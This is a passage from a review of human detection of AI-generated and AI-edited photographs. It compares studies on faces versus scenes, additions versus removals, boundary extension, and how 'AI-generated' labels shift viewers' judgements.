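Viewers recognised generated men and generated landscapes equally often. They were more accurate on men because they trusted the real photographs of men, whereas they took 44 per cent of the real landscapes for AI. This may be because Lu and colleagues collected the real pictures from Google Images and the photography site 500px, where landscapes often have dramatic light and strong colours. So the higher accuracy on people is not evidence that fake people look less real than fake scenery. Generated objects did pass as real much more often than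 generated people, but the study included only ten generated objects.

*As Good as a Coin Toss* reports the opposite order. Its 1,276 participants classified pictures, sound and video in surveys that imitated browsing a news feed. They correctly classified 46.6 per cent of pictures of faces, 49.9 per cent of food, 51.7 per cent of animals and 54.7 per cent of landscapes. The difference between faces and everything else was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, but it remained after the researchers controlled for which model had made the picture.

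This paper also attributes its result to the special way people perceive faces. According to the paper, we take in a face as a whole but recognise objects by their separate parts, so we are more likely to overlook a small error in a face. Roca and colleagues also start from people's expertise with faces, but they expect errors in faces to stand out. Since this expertise can explain either result, it can't predict which one to expect without some further condition.

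The two accounts might both be right, but about different errors. Seeing a face as a whole should help viewers notice a mouth that does not suit the eyes, as in Nebioglu and colleagues' slightly distorted celebrities, but it may not help them much with a strange patch of skin or a mismatched earring. Guo and colleagues found that two GANs, StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3, made mostly small, local errors like these. They also note that *As Good as a Coin Toss* included both GANs and newer generators without reporting accuracy for each. Neither experiment can therefore show whether faces in general are easier or harder to fake.

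### Why portrait studies disagree

Results vary widely among recent studies that used only pictures of people. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, tested 165 people on pictures of men and women and found an average accuracy of 53.8 per cent. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, reported an average of 85.2 per cent from 1,664 people. Both studies showed one picture at a time and asked whether it was real or AI. The published figures correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.2 in Pavão's test and about 2.1 in Kim and Kim's.

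The choice of AI pictures probably accounts for much of this. Pavão took the captions of real web photographs, such as one of a man walking through an airport, and used them as prompts for Midjourney v7. To test viewers on the hardest cases, Pavão ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic results, reasoning that people who post AI pictures also choose their best attempts.

*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* measured the effect of such selection. The researchers generated 482 new pictures from the prompts behind 39 of their hand-picked AI pictures, without choosing among the results. Viewers found 84 per cent of the new pictures easier to recognise as AI than the hand-picked picture from the same prompt. An experiment that uses only the best attempts therefore measures what a patient person can get from a generator, which may be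 far better than its ordinary output.

Accuracy also depends on the generator. Guo and colleagues randomly assigned 524 people to one of five generators and tested whether they could tell its faces from photographs in Flickr-Faces-HQ, a standard collection. Before participants had any training, their average accuracy on single pictures was 57 per cent for StyleGAN2 (2020), 65 per cent for StyleGAN3 (2021) and 72 per cent for GRAM-HD (2023), all of which are GANs. It was 89 per cent for Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) and 78 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025). Changing only the generator thus moved accuracy across almost the whole range between Pavão's result and Kim and Kim's.

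Faces from newer models were often easier to recognise as generated. More than half of the sampled faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-5 had what Guo and colleagues call an overly perfect and idealised style, which none of the GAN faces had. Neither of the newer models produced malformed teeth, which had been a weakness of the GANs. A generator can evidently produce correct anatomy and still make a person look too polished to be real.

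Kim and Kim used portraits that ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 had made as counterparts to photographs from Flickr-Faces-HQ. Participants often said they relied on a painting-like appearance, texture or intuition. Among participants using phones, those who mentioned texture scored 4.0 points higher than those who didn't, after adjustment for age, sex and other cues mentioned. This agrees with Guo and colleagues' finding that an artificial finish makes newer portraits easy to recognise. Kim and Kim first gave participants four practice pictures and told them the correct answers, which may have helped them learn what to look for.

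The averages also depend on who took part. In a later analysis of Kim and Kim's data, people in their 20s judged the portraits correctly 88.5 per cent of the time, compared with 65.9 per cent for people in their 60s. Accuracy fell more steeply with age on phones than on computers. A study with more young participants could therefore report a much higher average even if its pictures were no easier. Age is unlikely to explain Pavão's low result, however, because even Kim and Kim's oldest group did better. Pavão also recruited mainly through personal and professional networks, and expected these participants to know more about AI than most people.

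### Pictures without people

*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026), an experiment on photographs of objects, is a useful comparison because it used strong recent generators and did not select the best pictures. The researchers collected 200 photographs like those people submit in everyday legal disputes, showing things such as dented cars, spoiled food, cracked screens and receipts. A language model described each photograph, and six image generators each made one picture from the description. The researchers asked for the flaws of ordinary snapshots, including poor lighting and cluttered backgrounds, which should have reduced the glossy look that makes many generated portraits easy to recognise.

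The 136 participants each judged ten real and ten generated pictures and could answer "unsure". They were right in 64.8 per cent of the judgements they made. Their results for the six generators ranged from very high to near 50 per cent. The d′ values below use the overall false-alarm rate of 35.8 per cent.

| Generator | AI pictures recognised | d′ (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 1.84 |
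| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 1.32 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% | 0.68 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 0.43 |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 0.33 |

Participants judged about half the pictures from the two strongest generators, Gemini-3-Pro-Image and Flux-2-Max, to be synthetic, and only about a third of the real photographs. They could therefore tell the two kinds apart slightly better than by guessing, though far too poorly for their judgement to be useful in a dispute. Tan and colleagues describe the results for these generators as indistinguishable from chance, which is true if chance means recognising half the AI pictures.

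The subject of a picture mattered less than the generator that made it. The share of fakes that participants missed varied by about 16 points between the ten categories of evidence, but by 44.5 points between the six generators. Some of the variation between categories came from participants' general suspicion of certain kinds of picture. They missed only 29.1 per cent of the fake receipts, compared with 43.1 per cent of the fake pictures of damaged electronics, but they also called 51.3 per cent of the real receipts synthetic, compared with 31.2 per cent of the real electronics pictures. With those false alarms counted, they were slightly worse at telling real from fake for receipts (d′ = 0.52) than for electronics (d′ = 0.66).

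Comparing this experiment with the portrait studies cannot show whether people or objects look more real. Kim and Kim's 85 per cent for portraits is well above the 65 per cent for objects, but Pavão's 54 per cent is well below it. Besides what the pictures show, the studies in each comparison differ in their generator, participants and method of choosing pictures. Any of these other differences could shift the result by more than the 8-point gap between faces and landscapes in *As Good as a Coin Toss*.

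### The missing comparison

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have edited people and backgrounds in the same photographs and tested strangers on both. Deng varied the size and plausibility of edits but did not compare edits to people with edits to their surroundings. Nebioglu and colleagues compared portraits with street and indoor scenes, but the edits in that comparison were outside the faces.

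An older study, *Do You Know You Are Tracked by Photos That You Didn't Take* (2021), tested a system that hides people's identities by giving them different faces. The researchers showed participants photographs with and without replaced faces, each containing 4 to 10 faces, and asked whether they noticed any alteration. They concluded that it would be "really hard for human eyes" to tell the two apart. This suggests that strangers don't automatically reject an altered person. However, a single changed face among ten is easy to overlook, and the study had no altered backgrounds for comparison.

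In *RLDF*, Reddy and Das (2026) built a collection of more than two million face edits for testing detection software. Some edits replace the whole face, and others replace only the eyes, nose, mouth or eyebrows, or a combination of them. To make a partial edit, they swap the entire face, then copy the chosen part onto the original picture with a soft edge, so the rest of the photograph keeps its original pixels. An experiment could use the same procedure to change a person's mouth without altering the background.

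*Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement* (2026) describes photographs in which software changed the background and kept the main subject. It also includes authentic pictures that went through the same processing without the edit. Such controls would be valuable in a test of human viewers, because editing software can leave traces on a photograph even without visibly changing its content. If viewers distrusted the processed but unedited pictures as much as the edited ones, their distrust would not depend on whether the edit changed a person.

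In the same benchmark, programs that mark suspicious regions tended, before retraining, to mark the untouched person instead of the new background. People might make a similar mistake. One participant in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* wrote that a group in a picture looked "pasted onto background". A stranger who sees a real family in front of a false harbour might complain that the family looks unreal. It would therefore help to ask viewers both how real the whole photograph looks and which part makes them doubt it.

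### From generated pictures to edited photographs

Viewers' high accuracy at spotting generated portraits probably overstates how well strangers would notice a small edit to a person. A generated portrait can have an artificial finish everywhere, but if software changes only a mouth, most of the picture is still an ordinary photograph. The low detection rate for Microsoft's inpaintings fits this, though those edits covered randomly chosen regions and not faces in particular.

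Editors that regenerate the whole picture are a different case. Kim and Kim's AI portraits are the closest available comparison, because the models made new versions of people in existing photographs. Young adults easily recognised these portraits as AI-made. An instruction to change a daughter's smile or to brighten the sky could give the entire seafront photograph the same painted texture, and strangers might notice it. If strangers respond mainly to overall texture, they should find both results less real, by about the same amount.

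Strangers might still find altered people less real than altered surroundings if AI editors make characteristic mistakes with people. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* reports that Adobe Firefly often made people look unnaturally cheerful, and that the researchers had to generate such pictures repeatedly to get more realistic ones. A stranger could find such a smile false without having met the person. Some of Wu and colleagues' participants disliked broad smiles that the editor gave them, and strangers might have agreed for this reason.

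Those owners also complained that an altered face no longer looked like the right person, which studies of generated portraits cannot test. These studies therefore suggest that strangers would object to a smile that is badly drawn or oddly cheerful, but give no reason to expect them to reject a convincing smile that is not the person's own.

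## Whether the type of edit matters in itself

Owners rated removals and extensions as more real than modifications, but most of the modifications in Wu and colleagues' study changed people. These ratings therefore don't show whether owners would still rate the four edit types differently if the edits were of the same size and quality and affected the same content.

The type of edit should make little difference in itself to strangers, because it describes how the edited picture relates to its original, and strangers see only the edited picture. For example, deleting a passer-by from a promenade could produce exactly the same picture as repairing cracked paving in the same spot, though the first edit is a removal and the second a modification. Strangers would have no basis for rating the two results differently. The type can affect their judgement only through what it tends to leave in the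 picture, such as a new object that needs a shadow or a shadow whose object is gone. An owner who knows the original can respond to the type directly, perhaps because tidying a scene seems more honest than adding to it.

Types of edit also tend to differ in size. A new smile changes a small part of a photograph, while an extension can make up a third of the finished picture. Nebioglu and colleagues found that people recognised 68.1 per cent of ordinary inpaintings when the marked region was large and 61.2 per cent when it was small. Deng varied size and plausibility separately, but all the edits were replacements, so the study can't compare types of edit.

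A fair comparison of additions and removals could start with two genuine photographs of the same view, taken moments apart, one with a boat and one without. Researchers would use software to add a boat to the empty view and remove the boat from the other. Each edited picture would then have a genuine counterpart with the same content, so researchers could calculate d′ for each type of edit. No published experiment appears to have done this, but several compare some types of edit less strictly.

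### Hand-made edits and unfamiliar faces

In 2017, before generative tools were common, Nightingale, Wade and Watson compared several kinds of edit in *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?* One of the researchers altered photographs by hand with GIMP, a free image editor.

| Manipulation | Examples |
|---|---|
| Airbrushing | Whitening teeth, removing wrinkles, spots or sweat |
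| Addition or subtraction | Inserting a boat on a river, removing links from a bridge tower |
| Geometry | Slanting the top of a bridge at an impossible angle |
| Shadow | Flipping a face so that the light falls on its wrong side |
| Combined | All four in one photograph |

Airbrushing altered people, while the geometry edits mostly altered the surroundings. The researchers pooled additions and subtractions, so their results cannot show which is easier to notice.

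In the first experiment, 707 people each judged ten photographs, five of them altered, with no time limit. The question was "Do you think this photograph has been digitally altered?" They correctly judged 72 per cent of the originals and 60 per cent of the altered photographs, a d′ of 0.80. Anyone who answered yes then chose the region they thought was altered from a grid of nine. People located 45 per cent of the manipulations, compared with the 24 per cent expected from random choices.

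The second experiment used new photographs that one of the researchers had taken, which ruled out any earlier editing. Its 659 participants correctly judged 58 per cent of the originals and 65 per cent of the altered photographs, and d′ fell to 0.56. This time everyone had to choose a region, even after saying that a photograph was unaltered, and they located 56 per cent of the manipulations. On almost a fifth of the altered photographs, they correctly said that something had changed but chose the wrong place.

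The ranking of the edit types changed between the experiments. In the first, people detected geometry, shadow and combined manipulations more often than airbrushing, additions and subtractions. In the second, they did better on additions and subtractions than on geometry or shadows. Nightingale, Wade and Watson (2022) report in *Investigating age-related differences in ability to distinguish between original and manipulated images* that accuracy in the second experiment ranged from 40 per cent for airbrushing to 80 per cent for added or removed objects.

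Participants called 42 per cent of the untouched photographs altered, a false-alarm rate slightly above the 40 per cent hit rate for airbrushed ones. The corresponding d′ is about −0.05 for airbrushing and 1.04 for additions and subtractions, so viewers could not tell airbrushed photographs from untouched ones.

This is a useful test of the claim that altered people look less real, because the viewers did not know the people in the photographs. If altered people generally looked less real to strangers, the viewers should have been more suspicious of the airbrushed pictures than of the untouched ones.

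Participants evidently suspected the parts of the picture that airbrushing affects, such as faces, but the airbrushing left too little visible evidence for them to detect it. When they viewed the original versions, 25 per cent of their choices fell on regions that the researchers had airbrushed in the altered versions, about twice the share expected by chance. Only 9 per cent fell on regions where the researchers had added or removed objects.

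However, airbrushing is a mild edit. Removing a wrinkle alters far less of the face than adding a smile does, and it leaves the expression unchanged. The experiment is evidence against a general objection to altered images of people, but strangers might still object to a changed expression.

In the 2022 study, 15,873 people viewed the second experiment's photographs. Whether they both detected and located a manipulation was much more strongly associated with its type than with their age (0.43 against 0.08, on a scale from 0 to 1). The age difference also depended on the type of edit. With added or removed objects, people aged 60 to 75 succeeded 28.4 percentage points less often than people aged 15 to 30, but with airbrushing the age groups did about equally well. Nightingale and colleagues list declines in sharpness of vision and in visual attention as possible causes of the age difference.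 Better eyesight would help a viewer find an out-of-place object, but would help little with an edit that leaves almost no visible trace.

### The amount of change

People may detect airbrushing and added objects at different rates because the two edits change the photograph by different amounts. The researchers in the 2017 study compared every altered picture with its original, pixel by pixel, and averaged the differences in colour and lightness. In the second experiment, this average correlated at 0.80 with the share of people who detected the manipulation, which would account for about 64 per cent of the variation in detection across the 30 altered photographs.

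When the researchers averaged the results for each of the five kinds of manipulation, the correlation rose to 0.92. They concluded that the amount of change mattered more than whether the result was physically plausible. *Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?* (Nightingale, Wade and colleagues, 2019) later reported seven experiments on those two kinds of error. People again detected larger manipulations better, though they still did poorly.

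The correlation of 0.92 is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on only five points, and one of them is the combined manipulation, which contains all the changes of the other four and so gives viewers four chances to notice something. In the first experiment, the corresponding correlations were 0.34 for individual photographs and 0.68 for kinds of manipulation, and neither was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that file compression made the measurements in that experiment less accurate, which is plausible for the 0.34 correlation because compression changes pixels across the whole picture.

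It is also unclear how the amount of change could affect viewers who never saw the original. The researchers propose that people compare a photograph with their expectations of how scenes normally look, and that larger changes tend to depart further from these expectations. But a large change need not look odd. Replacing a grey sky with a blue one alters thousands of pixels, and the result is still an ordinary sky. The average difference probably predicted detection because the larger changes in this set of hand-made edits also left more visible flaws.

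The results fit the idea that the type of edit matters only because types differ in size and visible flaws, but they can't establish it, because no airbrushing in the set was as large as the biggest additions. To separate the effect of type from that of size, researchers would need photographs with extensive changes to faces and others with very small removals.

Many current editors regenerate the whole photograph, so the average pixel difference no longer measures the requested edit. In *Seeing the Edit*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained detection programs on edits by Nano-Banana, Google's image editor. The programs responded mainly to a trace that the editor leaves across the entire picture, and they still detected its output when the edit itself had been undone. Such programs react more to the use of an editor than to the type of edit. People may do something similar if they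 respond to the picture's overall texture.

### Learning to spot removals

Deep Angel, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in August 2018, tested only removals. It used one neural network to outline an object, such as a boat on the sea, and another to fill the gap with plausible background. *Human detection of machine manipulated media* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which visitors to the site saw two pictures and tried to pick the one from which Deep Angel had removed something. The site then showed them the right answer and offered another pair.

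By May 2019, visitors from 16,542 internet addresses had made 242,216 guesses, and 86 per cent were correct. Among people who saw at least ten pairs, accuracy rose from 78 per cent on the first pair to 88 per cent on the tenth. They took an average of 74 seconds to complete ten pairs.

These percentages are higher than those of the 2017 experiments partly because the task is easier. Someone judging a single picture must decide how much suspicion is enough to call it altered. Someone choosing between two pictures knows that one of them is altered, and only has to pick the more suspicious. Under the model behind d′, the expected shares of correct answers are

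one picture: Φ(d′/2)

two pictures: Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ reverses the function z, turning a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. The first formula assumes that the viewer has no leaning towards either answer. An accuracy of 78 per cent on pairs corresponds to a d′ of about 1.09, which would give only 71 per cent on single pictures. The later 88 per cent corresponds to a d′ of 1.66, or 80 per cent on single pictures.

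Visitors had other advantages that the formulas leave out. They knew that the edit was a removal, so they could ignore the objects in the picture and look for smudged background. The feedback also let them learn what this network's smudges looked like. They may also have picked up on differences in style unrelated to the edit, because visitors had uploaded the altered pictures, while the untouched ones came from a standard research collection.

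Visitors learned faster when the network had removed a person from the picture than when it had removed anything else. Groh and colleagues conjecture that a missing person, unlike a missing football or phone, leaves a feeling that something is absent. An empty place in the middle of a family group might well have that effect.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. The difference was statistically significant overall, but at only two of the ten individual positions in the sequence. Removing a person also tends to leave a bigger hole than removing a phone, and there were signs that visitors learned faster when the removed area was large. The result concerns the speed of learning, so it doesn't show that removals of people were easier to spot at the start.

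Deep Angel's removals were also crude by present standards, and visitors identified most of the altered pictures more than 90 per cent of the time. In the 2025 user study for *CannyEdit*, general users did no better than guessing, and the 41 experts picked the edited picture from each pair only 42.0 per cent of the time. The developers included only edits that followed the instruction well, but the result still makes the 78 and 88 per cent figures poor guides to how many removals people would notice now.

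### Recent comparisons of adding, removing and replacing

Nichols, Appapogu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-axis Analysis of Image Manipulation Localization*, collected human ratings of all three operations. Their dataset, AUDITS, contains news and everyday photographs edited with several inpainting tools. In a survey of 1,829 online workers, three people rated each picture. They saw it beside a copy with a transparent overlay marking the edited region, and answered whether the picture was manipulated, whether they could see a named object, whether the object looked realistic, and whether it looked natural in the background.

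The following results are for news photographs, with 500 edited pictures per tool. Replacement is a form of modification, and here it meant swapping an object for another of the same kind, such as one cat for another.

| Tool | Operation | Called manipulated | Object realistic | Object natural in background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLIGEN | Addition | 84.0% | 48.5% | 56.1% |
| Latent Diffusion | Removal | 81.6% | 54.6% | 59.5% |
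| Blended Diffusion | Replacement | 84.0% | 51.0% | 54.2% |
| GLIDE | Replacement | 80.4% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Stable Diffusion | Replacement | 79.2% | 54.1% | 65.2% |

Additions scored lowest for realism, but the table gives little support for ranking edit types. Only one tool made the additions and only one made the removals, so a low score could reflect a weak tool rather than a difficult type of edit. The three replacement tools differ by up to 8.5 points on realism, more than the 6.1 points between the addition and removal tools. That 6.1-point gap could also be chance, since each of those two tools had roughly 360 usable pictures. On the everyday photographs, where the survey did not include additions, removals scored 54.8 per cent for realism and replacements scored between 57.1 and 61.2.

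The survey's wording makes the removal scores especially hard to interpret. Nichols and colleagues discarded the realism answers of anyone who could not see the named object, but a successful removal should leave no object to see. Even so, workers reported seeing the object in 72.0 per cent of the removals from news photographs. The realism score for removals therefore comes from people who thought the object was still there, and doesn't measure how convincing its absence was.

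The high figures in the "called manipulated" column don't show that people could see the edits either. The overlay marked a region, which may have suggested that something was wrong with it. The survey included some untouched photographs, but the published table gives no false-alarm rate for them.

The tests of CannyEdit avoid one of these problems, because each tool performed all three operations. GPT-4o gave each result 0, 0.5 or 1 for how convincing it looked. The averages below are on a scale of 0 to 100.

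| Tool | Addition | Removal | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| KV-Edit | 65.6 | 70.1 | 65.5 |
| BrushEdit | 78.1 | 73.6 | 81.1 |
| FLUX Fill | 66.0 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| PowerPaint-FLUX | 84.9 | 78.2 | 86.8 |
| CannyEdit | 96.4 | 92.1 | 95.3 |

Scores for the three operations differ by less than 9 points within any one tool, while scores for the same operation differ by 24 to 31 points between tools. Removals scored lowest with three of the tools and highest with the other two, so no operation was consistently the most convincing. GPT-4o's ratings may not match people's, and each operation used different photographs. Still, if human viewers followed the same pattern, the choice of tool would matter far more than whether the edit added, removed or replaced something.

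The same study's human results combine the different types of edit, as do the overall figures in *EditInspector* (2025). Online workers in that study found significant visible flaws in 38 per cent of the AI edits they checked. Only 7.3 per cent of those edits were removals, compared with 35.8 per cent additions, so we can infer little from the overall figure about how well the removals turned out.

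### Added and missing objects

Research on perception gives another reason to expect people to notice additions more readily than removals. In 1985, the psychologists Anne Treisman and Janet Souther found that people quickly picked out a circle crossed by a short line among plain circles, but were much slower to find a circle without the line among crossed ones. In 1988, Kathy Pezdek and colleagues reported a similar asymmetry in memory. People who had studied drawings were better at noticing added details than missing ones.

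Neither experiment tested a stranger looking at one edited photograph. Treisman and Souther's participants could compare each circle with its neighbours, and Pezdek and colleagues' participants had seen the original drawing. A stranger who sees an empty promenade has no comparison that would reveal a missing passer-by. If a passer-by has been added, the viewer can check the face, the feet and the shadow. On this reasoning, removals should be harder to detect than additions of the same size, unless the rest of the scene implies that something is missing.

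Detection software can show the same order. *Order within Chaos* (2026) describes a program that scored consistently lower on removals than on additions and replacements. The proposed reason is that an inserted object differs in texture from the original scene, whereas a removal usually fills the gap with more of the surrounding grass or wall.

Software can use patterns in the pixels that people can't see, so this result is only suggestive about human viewers. But the proposed reason would apply to people as well. After a removal, the editor has to fill the gap with more of something already in the picture, such as grass, and small errors are hard to notice beside similar real grass. This would be a real difference between the types, but it would come from the content each type leaves behind, so an added patch of grass should be as hard to notice as one exposed by a removal.

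The asymmetry may matter less for owners. Those in Wu and colleagues' study had requested the edits, so they could easily notice a removal. Their high ratings for removals more likely reflect how good the new background looked.

### Extensions and memory beyond the frame

One explanation applies only to extensions. People often remember a photograph as showing more of a scene than it did, an error psychologists call boundary extension. Helene Intraub and Michael Richardson described it in 1989. They showed 37 students 20 photographs for 15 seconds each and later asked them to draw some from memory. In 95 per cent of the drawings, they included parts of the scene that would have been just outside the frame. In a second experiment, students who saw the same photographs again tended to judge them as closer up than before.

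The usual explanation is that people understand a photograph as showing part of a place that continues beyond its edges. They imagine the rest while they look, and later mistake some of what they imagined for what they saw.

An AI extension adds roughly what such a viewer has imagined. A father who remembers the seafront photograph as slightly wider than it is might therefore find a widened version closer to his memory than the original. This could help explain why owners rated extensions the most real of any edit type. It is only a hypothesis, because the experiments on boundary extension tested memory for ordinary photographs, not how real extended ones looked.

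Later research suggests the hypothesis is less general. Wilma Bainbridge and Chris Baker tested 1,000 varied pictures on 2,000 people in 2020 and found the opposite error, boundary contraction, about as often as boundary extension. People tended to remember pictures centred on an object as showing more of the surroundings than they did, and wide views of a scene as showing less. Bainbridge and Baker argued that earlier studies had relied too heavily on close-ups of objects. According to one later account, memory of a scene shifts towards the distance from which people would typically view it, which could produce either error.

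If boundary extension raises the ratings, it should do so for a tightly framed portrait but not for a sweeping view of the coast. An owner who remembers the coastal view as narrower than it was in the photograph should, if anything, find a widened version less faithful. People also usually misremember the edge of a picture by only a modest amount, while an editor can double the picture's width, so the effect may be too small to matter for such large edits.

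Wu and colleagues' ratings are weak evidence on this question. They cover only eight extensions, and the owners could compare each result with the original, which would have corrected a false memory of where its edges were. Plausible new background at the margins of a picture, where few viewers look closely, explains the high ratings at least as well as a false memory does.

A better test would show people close-ups and wide views, take the pictures away, and later ask them to rate how real the originals and slightly extended versions look. Another group would rate the same pictures without seeing the originals first. If memory is responsible, only the first group should favour the extended close-ups. If both groups rate them equally highly, the new background simply looks convincing.

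## Whether knowing about the edit changes the judgement

Wu and colleagues' participants knew what they had asked the editor to change, and they rated each result against the original. In a detection task such as Deng's, viewers have to work out whether anything changed. Either situation can raise or lower a realness score, so a photo's owner and a stranger might rate the same picture differently because they know different things about the edit.

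### Owners who requested the edit

Owners may rate an edit generously because it is partly their own work. In Wu and colleagues' study, the participant who added a symbolic root and flower to her photograph thought the picture helped her remember "perhaps because it was edited by my own command". Another asked for a model of his planned house on a table and found it "quite impressive" that the AI had worked out what he wanted. Pleased owners may give a high score for realness because they find the result clever. Wu and colleagues did not measure pride, so its effect on the ratings is unknown.

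Liking a picture may also affect what people believe about its origin. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), a study of art, people shown unlabelled works tended to credit their favourites to human artists, whatever the true source. Those who mainly looked for technical errors did so just as much. People may also have preferred some works because they took them to be human. Owners already knew that AI had made the changes, but liking a result could still have made it seem more believable to them.

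Knowing about an edit can also lower the score. An owner who asked for a hand to be moved out of a pocket will look closely at that hand, while a stranger may never notice it. Some owners may also mark down a flawless edit because they know it shows something untrue.

Owners knew about every edit, so this knowledge can explain the lower ratings for people only if it lowers ratings more for edits to people than for edits to surroundings. It could do so if owners inspect a new smile more closely than a new sky, or consider it a more serious falsehood. Researchers could test this by giving owners an untouched copy of a photograph and telling them that AI had slightly adjusted either the face or the sky. The accurate rating on Wu and colleagues' scale would be 3, so a lower average would have to come from the owners' belief about the edit.

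### Strangers who suspect an edit

Strangers in a detection task do not know what changed, but they can tell from the question that something may have. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier studies in which warnings made people more sceptical of videos, whether or not the videos were deepfakes. Such a warning makes people more likely to call something fake without making them better at telling fake from real. Someone leafing through a family album has had no warning, so detection tasks probably overstate how often people would question an edited photograph in everyday life.

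### Varying the picture and the label separately

To isolate the effect of knowing that AI was involved, researchers have to vary a picture's origin and its label independently. *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* (Long, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that did this. The researchers started with professional stock photographs of 12 people and used the app Remini to generate a new portrait of each. In December 2023, 817 American adults each rated three pictures, either all photographs or all AI portraits. The caption either disclosed that an AI tool had generated the picture or credited an agency called Stunning Headshots LLC, so some captions were false.

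Participants rated the quality of each picture using four statements, including "This is a good photo" and one about whether the picture represented the person accurately. They also rated the person on adjectives such as "likable" and "honest". The table shows how much each factor changed the average rating.

| | Picture quality (1–7) | Person's social attractiveness (1–9) | Person's trustworthiness (1–9) |
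|---|---|---|---|
| AI portrait instead of photograph | +0.21 | +0.11 | +0.12 |
| AI caption instead of agency credit | −0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Only the two effects on quality were statistically significant, and both were small, at about 0.16 and 0.12 standard deviations. The label therefore changed how viewers judged the picture but not, on average, how they judged the person shown. It may still have a small effect on judgements of the person, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for its effect on trustworthiness runs from about −0.27 to 0.17 points.

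Long and colleagues' main measure covered the quality of the photos, not how real they looked. It left out the statement closest to realness, "This photo looks like it has been edited". When they added that statement and one about whether a skilled photographer took the picture, the label's effect grew from −0.149 to −0.179, so ratings on the two extra statements must have shifted by roughly 0.24 points on average. This is partly unsurprising, since the alternative caption credited a photography agency. That credit may also have raised the ratings of the pictures that carried it, and because no group saw the pictures without a caption, the experiment cannot show how much of the difference came from the AI label.

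Long and colleagues also report that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI responded more favourably to labelled AI portraits. Their coefficients imply that the AI label lowered quality ratings of AI portraits by about 0.5 points among people one standard deviation below average in self-rated knowledge, but raised them by about 0.2 points among people one standard deviation above. On real photographs, the same label barely changed the less knowledgeable group's ratings and lowered the more knowledgeable group's by about 0.3 points.

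Long and colleagues suggest that AI use seems more normal to people who know about it. This would not explain why the same people gave lower ratings to real photographs with an AI label, though they may have sensed that the label was wrong. The finding is exploratory, and participants rated their knowledge only after seeing the pictures, so the pictures could have influenced those ratings.

### Looking real and being true

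Long and colleagues' participants judged the quality of a portrait, but in many label experiments participants judge whether a picture shows something that happened. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) showed 12 posts to 877 Instagram users in Germany. Half the posts contained real news photographs, and half contained pictures that AI had generated or altered. For each post, participants answered "Did the event shown in the image above actually take place?"

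One group saw no labels. The other two saw a label on three of the six AI pictures, which read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. The "AI-generated" label lowered scores by 0.27 standard deviations and the "Misleading" label by 0.28, both about 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Pawelczyk and colleagues infer that viewers treat any label as a general warning and pay little attention to its wording.

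Two online experiments on political pictures, reported in *It Works When It Works*, had a different result. AI labels made people see less human involvement in a picture, whether or not AI had made it, but did not affect whether they thought it was truthful. The choice of pictures may explain the disagreement. Pawelczyk and colleagues labelled only AI pictures, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring, which never happened. A label on such a picture may have confirmed a doubt that viewers already had.

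In *The Ethics of Seeing*, a conference presentation, Ho and Skarratt (2026) come closest to separating how real a picture looks from whether it seems true. They showed 709 adults three unedited pictures, one each as news, advertising and social media content, and described them as unedited, Photoshopped or AI-generated. People judged pictures described as altered to be further from the truth and less acceptable. In a comment below the abstract, Ho explains that "perceived authenticity" measured whether a picture looks realistic or genuine, and that the descriptions did not affect it.

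The result suggests that hearing about an edit can make a picture seem less true without making it look less like a photograph. However, genuine photographs contain no editing errors for viewers to find. If a picture really has been edited, a label could also make people look harder and notice an error they would otherwise have missed.

Owners could have used Wu and colleagues' realness scale to record either judgement. But if they had marked pictures down simply for being altered, every kind of edit should have scored below 3, and only face edits had a reported average that low. Knowing that AI had changed a photograph was evidently not enough to make it seem unreal to most owners.

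### Labels for edits and for generated pictures

Most label experiments use "AI-generated" or a general warning, even for photographs that AI has only altered. *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"* (2026), a review of 47 studies on the credibility of news, offers little evidence on how viewers respond to labels on edited photographs. Only 10 of the studies tested any disclosure, most of the material was text, and many studies did not fully report the wording or placement of their labels.

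*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared several label wordings in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Journalists or fact-checkers had already identified all the pictures as both AI-generated and misleading. According to Pawelczyk and colleagues, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations and "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. People associate "manipulated" with deception, so the difference probably reflects their assumptions about motive rather than about how much of the picture had changed.

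An "AI-generated" label may lead viewers to overestimate how much of a photograph AI changed. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite an experiment in which such labels reduced trust in headlines, even true ones, because people assumed that AI had written the whole text. A stranger who saw the label on a family's seafront photograph with a brightened sky might likewise conclude that the family did not exist. This is still a conjecture for photographs, because no published experiment appears to have asked viewers how much of a labelled photograph they think AI changed.

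In *Illegally beautiful*, an experiment with 480 people, disclosing that pictures in influencers' sponsored posts had been retouched lowered consumers' trust, whether the disclosure was brief or detailed. The experiment measured trust, so the pictures may have looked as real with a disclosure as without one.

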